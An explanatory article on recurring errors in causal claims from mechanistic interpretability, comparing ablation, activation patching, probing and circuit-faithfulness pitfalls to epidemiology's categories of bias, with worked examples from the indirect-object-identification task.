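# Recurring errors in causal claims from mechanistic interpretability

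## How researchers test what causes a model's output

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that cause it. A network learns its behaviour from data, and its developers design the training process but almost never know what procedures it has produced. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, which is to break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis. Some researchers instead start from a concept, such as truthfulness, and look for the parts that correspond to it.

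Conclusions in mechanistic interpretability tend to be causal claims ("this part of the network produces that behaviour"), and researchers usually test them by altering the part and watching the output. A fairly small number of errors recur in these claims. A researcher may attribute to one part an effect that another part produces, push the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, or tune a test until it gives the hoped-for answer. Epidemiologists encounter similar errors when they study whether a drug or a habit causes a disease, and they have long had names for them.

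### A transformer as a running sum

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information between token positions. The MLP block works on each position separately and contains many simple units called neurons.

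Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer's computation as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP block reads the current vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

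An activation is the set of numbers that a part of the network computes on a given input. A component is a part that researchers can alter separately, such as a head, an MLP block or a neuron. Because components only add to the stream, a researcher can change one contribution without changing the earlier ones. Later contributions may still change, since altering a head in layer 3 changes the input to everything in layer 4 and above. The stream also has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. A meaningful quantity therefore may not sit in any single number.

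Indirect object identification (IOI) is one of the field's most studied tasks. The model sees a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue it with "Mary". One can find the answer by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this task. This early OpenAI language model is very small by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

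They scored the model mainly by its logit difference, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its average probability was only 49%, since other words could also fill the slot. The logit difference leaves those words out. It is also unaffected by any component that raises both names' logits equally, for instance because a name would fit there. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly for that reason.

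### What each method changes or measures

In an ablation, researchers replace a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, and measure how the output changes. The choice of value can affect their conclusion.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates its advantage over ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A component's activation there may represent that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation removes all of this information. Patching in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language. Patching therefore always measures the effect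 of the difference between two particular prompts.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI has 26 attention heads. Researchers run a circuit alone by ablating everything outside it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For IOI, one could collect a head's activations on a few thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether the first or second name is repeated, and train the classifier to predict the label. Probing does not change the model. High accuracy means that the activations contain information a classifier can use to predict the label.

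A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small model that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. In the notation of *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, an encoder turns the activation x into a long list of weights f(x), most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x approximately as W·f(x) + b, where the columns of W are the learned directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active weights, but not finding the directions that the model being studied uses. For this reason, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) classes SAEs as correlational, although a researcher can test a feature causally by ablating or patching it.

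Steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction v to an activation h while the model runs, so h becomes h + αv. The researcher observes how the output changes as the strength α increases. The direction often comes from a sparse autoencoder or a probe.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a subspace of activations, or set of directions, where patching produces a wanted output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, motivate it with a toy network that decides whether two inputs are both true. The network outputs "true" when the sum of its two inner units exceeds 1.8. On the input (false, true) the units hold −0.34 and 0.94; on (true, true) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Patching the first unit's value from the (true, true) run into the (false, true) run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so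 the output stays "false", because each unit holds a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the pair of units by 20 degrees, patching the first of the new coordinates and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the output becomes "true", as it should if the first input were changed to true. The right rotation is unknown in a real network, so DAS uses gradient descent to find one that makes the patched outputs match those of a hypothesised algorithm.

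### Scoring a patch and scoring a circuit

Write x for the original input, x′ for the corrupted input (the altered prompt that supplies the replacement activation), c for a component and Y for the output score, here the logit difference. The patching effect is

Effect of c = Y(x, with c set to its value on x′) − Y(x)

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses this order of subtraction. Other papers use the opposite order, so the sign of a published effect means little until the reader has checked which order was used.

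In this example, x is the Mary and John sentence, and x′ is "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The logits below are invented.

| Run | Logit for Mary | Logit for John | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted sentence | 11.6 | 15.0 | −3.4 |
| Original, head A patched | 14.2 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| Original, head B patched | 13.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

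Head A has an effect of 1.9 − 3.5 = −1.6. Patching it moves the model about 23% of the way from its original preference to the corrupted one, a total distance of 6.9. Head B has an effect of zero because patching it lowers the logits for Mary and John equally, by 2.0, and the score measures only the difference between them. The patch may well have changed the probability of each name.

The value of −1.6 is specific to this pair of sentences. The corrupted sentence changes both the indirect object and the position of that name. If the researcher had used "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave a drink to", the names would have changed but their positions would have stayed the same. A head that carries only the position of the repeated name would then show no effect. Researchers average over many pairs, which makes the number more stable, but it still depends on how the corrupted sentences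 differ from the originals.

Researchers can also do the reverse and copy an activation from the original run into the corrupted one to see whether the model answers "Mary" again. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the version in the formula noising. The two can give different results for the same component, because noising shows whether the model needed the intact activation to keep its answer, while denoising shows whether that activation was enough to restore it.

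For a whole circuit the usual score is faithfulness, how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. Wang and colleagues took the gap in average logit difference between the full model and the circuit. It was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio instead:

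Faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

The "empty" score is the model's score with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the empty one 0.3 and the circuit 3.1, faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.3) / (3.5 − 0.3), or about 0.88. A value of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the empty model, and 1 means it matches the full model. According to the benchmark paper, researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

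A circuit can also score well while missing parts. Wang and colleagues built a cruder IOI circuit that left out several groups of heads, and its gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the circuit they proposed. The omissions became apparent when they knocked out more heads, because the full model could still do the task in cases where the crude circuit failed.

### Four claims of rising strength

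"This head handles the names" can mean at least four things.

The weakest claim about a component is that a researcher can read a property from it, and a probe is enough to support that. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model refusing a request. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could drive both the layer's activations and the refusal, with no causal path through the layer.

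A stronger claim is that altering the component changes the output. Supporting it requires an intervention, such as the one that gave −1.6 for head A. The result supports the claim only for the prompts, replacement value and score that the researcher used. Steering supports a claim of the same strength. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, that doesn't show whether the model uses the direction when it is polite without steering.

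A stronger claim is that the component matters for this task in particular. Many components may be doing something that every task needs, and breaking one of those will damage IOI along with everything else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this across six tasks and five models by ablating circuits of heads and MLP blocks and measuring the loss of accuracy. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and make-up, so the circuits did affect the output. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other five tasks' circuits did on average. With a different method for finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but they varied widely between examples of the same task.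 The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

The strongest of the four claims is that the component performs a named computation. Wang and colleagues call three heads "name movers", meaning that they attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Ablation alone doesn't establish this, because it measures the size of a head's contribution and reveals very little about its content. So they also examined what the heads do with their input. On average, the heads directed 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. They then computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence of copying, at least on sentences of this type. A claim about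 a computation also implies predictions for untested sentences, so it is more useful than the weaker claims but easier to get wrong.

Most of the recurring errors involve making a stronger claim than the experiment supports. For example, an experiment may show only that altering a component changes the output, while the paper's abstract describes what the component computes. To estimate how common such wording is, Joshi and colleagues used language models, with some human checking, to compare 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The share fell to 47.0% when they allowed for conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures measure wording, and a loosely worded finding may still be true. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification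 Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe the same error in papers that present high faithfulness scores as proof of a mechanism without stating the assumptions this conclusion requires.

Even the modest claim that altering head A changes the output can be false if the patching code has a bug or the sample of prompts happens to be unrepresentative.

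## Epidemiology's categories of bias and their counterparts in neural networks

A bug in the patching code and an unlucky sample of prompts can both produce a wrong number, but testing more prompts will fix only the unlucky sample. Epidemiologists call an error systematic if it would remain in an infinitely large study, as the bug would, and random if it shrinks as the study grows. They usually sort systematic errors into confounding, selection bias and information bias.

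### Confounding, selection bias and information bias

Confounding is bias from a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives the example of aspirin and stroke. Doctors prescribe aspirin more often to people with heart disease, who are also more likely to have a stroke. Aspirin users may therefore have more strokes even if aspirin causes none.

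In the textbook's main example, 13 of 20 invented patients receive a heart transplant, and 7 of the 13 die (54%). Of the 7 patients who don't receive one, 3 die (43%). The risk ratio is 1.26, so transplants look harmful. But 9 of the 12 patients in critical condition receive a transplant, compared with 4 of the 8 others. With or without a transplant, two thirds of the critical patients die, as do a quarter of the others. The transplant has no effect on the risk of death, and the ratio of 1.26 comes entirely from doctors giving more transplants to sicker patients.

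Selection bias comes from restricting an analysis according to a variable affected by both the treatment (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it). *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) describes a study of whether postmenopausal oestrogen causes heart attacks. The researchers compare women who have had a heart attack with controls who have not, but they recruit too many of the controls from women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against hip fractures, so the control group contains unusually few oestrogen users, and oestrogen appears to cause heart attacks even if it has no effect on them.

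Randomising the treatment doesn't rule out selection bias, because people can drop out afterwards. Hernán and Robins give a hypothetical trial of a wasabi supplement with 60 participants. The risk ratio for death is 1 in the whole group but 0.89 among the people who stay in the trial, so the supplement appears to protect them.

Information bias comes from errors in measuring the treatment, the outcome or another variable in the analysis. Suppose researchers ask mothers after delivery how much alcohol they drank while pregnant. A birth defect may affect what a mother remembers, in which case the outcome influences the measurement of the treatment. Such errors can create an association where no effect exists. Errors unrelated to the treatment or outcome more often dilute a real effect. If a treatment raises the share of people who do something from 20% to 60%, and an assistant misses half of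 all cases, the study will record a rise from 10% to 30%. But Hernán and Robins note that when a treatment has more than two levels, even unrelated errors can reverse a trend.

The categories overlap. "Healthy worker bias", for example, is confounding when researchers compare factory workers with the general public, because good health helps people both have a job and live longer. It is selection bias when they study only employees who are still at work. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, uses "confounding" for both structures, and argues that some biases from studying too narrow a population are formally equivalent to measurement errors. The name for a bias is therefore partly a matter of convention, and its structure matters more because it determines the remedy.

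### Conditions for a causal claim

Consistency is the condition that people who received a treatment had the outcome they would have had under that treatment as the researcher defines it. It fails when one name covers several treatments. Hernán and Robins imagine making a man called Zeus gain 20 kg by the age of 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. "The effect of gaining 20 kg" therefore has no single value, even for one man. Taking a weight-loss pill, by contrast, is a well-defined treatment.

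Even two randomised trials with the same protocol can disagree for this reason. In another of the textbook's examples, high-risk patients in one trial go to experienced surgeons, and almost nobody dies. In the other trial, surgeons are assigned regardless of risk, and many high-risk patients die.

Some researchers think this condition is too strict. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that it would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity, high blood pressure or a BRCA1 mutation as causes. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, defends a framework in which causal relations exist whether or not anyone can intervene, and manipulation is just a convenient way to study them.

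The dispute hardly matters for activations, because a researcher can set a head's output to a stated list of numbers, which is at least as definite as taking a pill. It matters a great deal for concepts. "Making the model more truthful" is closer to gaining 20 kg, because many different changes might achieve it and each could have its own side effects. Language model researchers have already made this point by citing Hernán's "Does Water Kill?" (2016), which argues that nobody can coherently ask whether obesity causes death without specifying how they would change a person's weight.

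Obesity research also offers a partial remedy. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to assign people at random to several interventions that cause weight loss in different ways. If health improves by similar amounts under each intervention, weight loss itself becomes a more plausible explanation. Similarly, an interpretability researcher could ablate a head with several replacement values and check whether the results agree.

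Positivity is the condition that every relevant kind of person in the population had some chance of receiving each treatment. In symbols, Pr(A = a | L = l) > 0, where A is the treatment and L is the set of characteristics the researcher must adjust for. If doctors gave a transplant to every critical patient, the data would contain no information about how critical patients do without one.

Transportability concerns whether a finding holds in a population other than the one studied. A transplant programme that works well in one city may do worse in another because the surgeons there have less experience.

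A negative control is a comparison in which the claimed cause can't have an effect, so any apparent effect is a sign of bias. Hernán and Robins use the example of aspirin and blood pressure. Suppose aspirin users' blood pressure is 6 points higher than non-users', but was already 8 points higher before aspirin was available to them. Aspirin can't have caused the earlier gap. If the confounding stayed the same size, aspirin's estimated effect on its users is 6 − 8 = −2 points, and a study without the earlier measurement would have got the sign wrong. Hernán and Robins recommend Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) for a general introduction to negative controls.

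### The mapping

The table below matches each category of bias with an error in interpretability. The directions of bias it lists are only tendencies. For instance, confounding can hide a real effect when the confounder's influence is in the opposite direction to that effect.

| Epidemiological category | Form in interpretability | Usual direction of error | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | The labels or prompt pairs vary in more than the property that the researcher names | Overstates the role of that property | Use prompts in which the properties vary separately |
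| Selection bias | The researcher keeps the prompts, examples or components that fit the hypothesis | Overstates the effect | Fix the selection rule in advance and test on fresh prompts |
| Information bias | The patching code has a bug, the score is saturated or the labels are wrong | Unrelated errors usually shrink effects; others can go either way | Run the code on a case with a known answer, and compare several scores |
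| Failure of consistency | "Removing the head" covers several interventions with different results | Either way | Repeat with several replacement values |
| Failure of positivity | The intervention puts the network in a state that it never reaches on ordinary text | Often overstates importance | Compare the altered activations with natural ones |
| Failure of transportability | The researcher extends a finding from one prompt template or model to others | Overstates how widely it holds | Test on other templates and models |
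| Random error | The result depends on a small or unlucky sample | Either way, but upwards if researchers report only the largest effects | Resample the prompts and report the spread |
| No close counterpart | Training the intervention creates the effect that it is supposed to detect | Overstates | Train the same intervention on a network with random weights |

Negative controls belong in the last column because they can detect bias. One example is patching between two prompts that don't differ in the property under study. If the score moves as much as it did between prompts that do differ, something other than that property is moving it.

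Several of these links already appear in published papers. Joshi and colleagues describe confounding by an earlier layer, and they trace failures of model editing to untested assumptions about transportability. Model editing changes a network's weights to alter a particular fact or behaviour, and the old answer can return when a user rephrases the question. The link to consistency comes from the use of Hernán's 2016 paper. Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a statistical estimation problem, which covers random error. The table adds the matches for selection bias, information bias and positivity, which are based on structural similarity. Nobody has shown that the medical remedies work equally well on networks.

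### Where the analogy breaks down

A patient either takes aspirin or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Bulbulia calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Interpretability researchers mostly avoid it because they can run the Mary and John sentence both with and without head A patched. The effect of −1.6 in the earlier example is an exact individual effect for that pair of sentences, calculated without averaging or making assumptions about similar people.

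The closest medical design is a crossover experiment, in which the same person receives each treatment in turn. Hernán and Robins list three strong conditions for identifying individual effects this way: the earlier treatment must have no lingering effect, the treatment effect must not change over time, and neither must the untreated outcome. They consider the first condition implausible for the treatments in their book. A network with fixed weights, restarted from the same input, meets all three.

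Ordinary confounding of the treatment also disappears, because the researcher patches head A for every sentence, whatever the sentence contains. There is no equivalent of doctors giving aspirin more often to people with heart disease, so the researcher doesn't need to randomise. This is a big advantage, and it probably explains why many interpretability papers pay little attention to confounding. However, confounding still arises in at least three ways.

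Confounding enters most directly through the labels used to train a probe. Training a probe involves no intervention on the model, so the probe's accuracy is observational evidence. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 prompts, of which a model refuses half, and that 90% of the refused prompts and 5% of the others mention weapons. A probe that detects only the mention of weapons would predict refusal with 92.5% accuracy, even if the model's refusals depend on something else, such as the user's apparent intent.

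Prompt pairs can also differ in several ways. The corrupted Mary and John sentence changes both the indirect object and its position, so a researcher who described the treatment as "changing the indirect object" could mistake a head that tracks position for one that tracks the indirect object's identity. This only loosely resembles confounding, because the researcher wrote both changes into the prompt, whereas heart disease influences who receives aspirin. A better comparison might be a trial in which everyone who gets the drug also gets physiotherapy. Such a trial correctly measures the combined effect of the two treatments, but it would be a mistake to attribute that effect to the drug alone.

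Finally, a single intervention may change several things inside the network. Joshi and colleagues warn that a steering direction can mix several concepts. A direction that makes a model more polite may also make its answers longer or vaguer. Zeus's weight presents the same problem, since no one can change it without changing his diet, his exercise or something else that might affect his heart.

The match with positivity is loose for a different reason. In medicine, a failure of positivity leaves researchers without data, whereas an interpretability researcher can set an activation to any value, however unusual, and still measure the output. That measurement correctly describes how the network responds to the unusual value, but it may be a poor guide to what the component does on ordinary text, which is usually what the researcher wants to know.

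Some errors in interpretability have no close counterpart in epidemiology. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains the intervention itself until patching produces the wanted output, and researchers can then mistake that success for evidence of how the network works without the intervention. Epidemiologists worry about analysts who try many analyses until one gives a striking result, but that search leaves the drug unchanged. They don't adjust a drug's composition until the trial succeeds and then present the success as evidence of how the body works without the drug.

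Compensation also falls outside epidemiology's categories of bias. When researchers ablate one attention head, other heads may take over part of its function, much as a donor's remaining kidney grows after the other is removed. The experiment correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but it is a mistake to treat that effect as the head's normal contribution.

Epidemiologists also rarely have to decide what their units are, because patients are separate people. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so the researcher chooses which directions to treat as variables, and a different choice can lead to a different causal explanation. This problem resembles the vagueness of "obesity" but is more severe, because the candidate variables may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

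### Sorting claims by Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues propose a different scheme, which sorts experiments by the kind of question they can answer rather than by what went wrong in them. Its three levels, association, intervention and counterfactual, come from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one.

They apply all three levels to the refusal example. Here h stands for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses. An associational question is whether h helps predict y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A probe is enough to answer it.

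An interventional question is whether replacing h with a chosen value h̃ makes refusals more or less common. To answer it, the researcher compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than observed it. A difference supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result would hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

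A counterfactual question concerns one case. Suppose a jailbreak x₀ has succeeded, with activations h₀ and a harmful response y₀. What change to h₀ would have made the model refuse? The answer supports a claim about that one run, and extending that claim to other prompts requires a model of the causal structure.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because a researcher can rerun the jailbreak with the altered activation and the same random seed, and see whether the model refuses. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. After a change in layer 3, later layers could respond to it or keep their original activations, and these are two different counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues' list of open problems includes the question of when patching gives a true counterfactual answer.

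They also describe a gap within a level, which occurs when the evidence fits more than one answer. If patching a set of components shifts the output, other sets might shift it equally well, and the original set might not be necessary. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because many different sets of features can achieve nearly the same training score. Lin and Liu's audit of undisclosed assumptions in published papers is about gaps of this kind.

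This scheme catches overstatements that the bias categories miss. For example, researchers might run a patching study with clean code, well-matched prompts and a very large sample, then report that they have found "the circuit" for a task. Their estimate could be correct and free of every bias in the table, but the word "the" would still be wrong if a second circuit would work equally well.

A treatment can have an average effect of zero and still affect every individual. Hernán and Robins describe a transplant that raises the risk of death in women and lowers it equally in men, so the average effect is zero. A head could likewise raise the logit difference on half of a researcher's prompts and lower it by the same amount on the other half. The average of zero would be accurate, but it would be a poor reason to call the head irrelevant.

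But the levels provide little help when a claim matches its evidence and the number is still wrong, for example because the patching code has a bug or the researcher chose the prompts because they worked. Suppose a researcher sets a head's activation to zero and reports only that the logit difference fell by 2. The claim and the evidence are both interventional, so they match. However, the head may never produce a value of zero, and part of the fall may come from later layers receiving an input unlike anything they received in training.

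## Why removing a component can misstate its importance

Setting an attention head's output to zero may give a very different estimate of its importance than ablating it another way. Some of the measured damage can come from the replacement value rather than the removal, which makes the head look more important than it is. The head can also look less important than it is, because other parts of the network can make up for its loss.

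### Several treatments with one name

An ablation replaces a component's activation on input x, A(x), with another value, a. In zero ablation, a is zero. In mean ablation, a is the average activation over a dataset, which the researcher has to choose. In resample ablation, a is A(x′), the activation on another input picked at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed optimal ablation, where a is the constant that keeps the ablated model's outputs as close as possible, on average, to the original ones. Li and Janson search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

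Suppose a head writes the number 6 to the residual stream when the first name in the sentence is the right answer, and 4 when the second name is. One later component treats a number above 5 as indicating the first name and a number below 5 as indicating the second. It adds 1 to the logit difference if the indicated name is right, subtracts 1 if it is wrong, and does nothing at exactly 5. Another later component adds 2 whenever the number is at least 3, whichever name is right. The intact model's logit difference is therefore 3 on every prompt.

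| Ablation | Number written | Score on prompts where the head would write 6 | Score on prompts where it would write 4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Resample | 6 or 4, at random | 3 or 1 | 3 or 1 | 1 |

Mean ablation removes only the variation, which is the information about which name is right. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which the second component relies on, so the loss is three times as large. The optimal constant in this example is also 5, if the researcher measures closeness by squared error.

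All of these losses are correct, but "the effect of ablating the head" has no single value, just as "the effect of gaining 20 kg" had none for Zeus. This is a failure of consistency, and the analogy with epidemiology is close on this point.

Zero ablation also does something odd to individual prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different ablations on a common scale. They take a pair of prompts x and x′ with opposite answers, and write m for the midpoint of the component's two activations and Δ for A(x′) − A(x). A replacement value v then has the dose

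λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the activation from the other prompt. In the example above, mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and resample ablation gives 1 or −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of −5 on prompts where the head would write 6, and +5 on prompts where it would write 4. So on half the prompts, "removing" the head multiplies its signal by five. The only reason the table doesn't show this is that the later component's response depends on the direction of the signal, not its size.

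Mean ablation isn't perfectly neutral either. Ahmad and colleagues note that its dose is near zero on average but can be large for individual pairs, because the formula divides by Δ. When a component barely distinguishes two prompts, Δ is small, so even a small gap between the mean and their midpoint produces a large dose.

### How much the choice has changed results

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They ablated each attention head and MLP block separately and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of that under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation.

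Li and Janson explain the gap by distinguishing deletion from spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement value inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of values that no input would produce. Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes everything the component carried about it, so Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond that of the optimal ablation to spoofing. For the median component, this excess is two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation.

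Ablation does not fully preserve the order of components' importance, because it does not increase the loss by the same factor for every component. Li and Janson compared the rankings from several ablation methods with a reference ranking from a more careful replacement, the activation from the same sentence with random names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

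These results depend on Li and Janson's definition of a component's importance as the smallest drop in performance that removing it could cause. In the 5 ± 1 example, optimal ablation does not count the head's constant towards its importance, even though the second component would stop working without that constant. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what information the head provides about each sentence, but not for one who wants to know everything that depends on the head.

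The choice of ablation can reverse a conclusion. One informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B measured how ablating attention heads changed the activation of an SAE feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Setting one head's output to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which looked like good evidence that the head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in that layer changed the activation by more than about 14%. The experiment covered one layer of one model and didn't include resample ablation, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

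Circuits raise the same problem on a larger scale, because running a circuit alone means ablating everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections between them, or entire paths from input to output
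- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same choices about how to run the ablation. They then varied the ablation procedure and retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported to recover 87% of the full model's logit difference.

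| Change to the original test | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (clearly so for heads, not for connections) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate the mean activation from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

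Ablating connections at specific positions gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at specific positions, so this test fits their claim best. Some other combinations gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues think researchers who had started with a different procedure might have found a different circuit.

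The last row of the table can matter a great deal, because averaging before dividing can give a very different result from dividing first. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Calculating each percentage first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. You can't tell from either figure that the circuit was too weak on one prompt and far too strong on the other.

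Scores on the real prompts varied in this way too. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so 87% poorly describes what it does on a typical sentence. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### Does each ablation answer a different question?

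Miller and colleagues largely hold that ablation methods disagree because they measure different things, and that each is legitimate. They write that "the ablation partly determines the task".

Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose weights other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its correct explanation was already known. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so this signal is like the output of the 5 ± 1 head without the variation. Resample ablation replaces the signal with an identical copy, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the signal and makes the connection seem essential.

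An earlier study defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested three search methods that relied on resample ablation, and the methods appeared to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resample ablation and made all three methods search over connections, each method found it perfectly.

For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation would suit a researcher who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. But it works for this purpose only if the average comes from similar sentences, because an average over ordinary web text would also remove the cue that a name comes next. A description of mean ablation therefore doesn't fully specify the treatment unless it names the dataset.

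The reply is persuasive for mean, resample and optimal ablation, which answer questions someone might want to ask. It is less convincing for zero ablation. The zero point of a head's output is arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues noted, and it is hard to think of a question that would be answered by changing the output by −5 on some prompts and +5 on others. Even where the reply succeeds, it requires researchers to state their question before choosing an ablation, and readers can't compare two importance scores just because both papers call them ablation effects.

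### Compensation by other components

The second problem is that when a researcher removes a head, later components may change what they do in response, which is called self-repair. The output may then barely change even if the head did a lot, and the researcher can wrongly conclude that it did little. Choosing the ideal replacement value wouldn't solve this problem.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. A layer's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they resample-ablate the layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had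 expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output.

This happened because later layers changed. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a slightly later attention layer contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Late MLP blocks, which pushed the preferred answer's logit down in the intact model, pushed it down less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the compensating response accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

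Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn such backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

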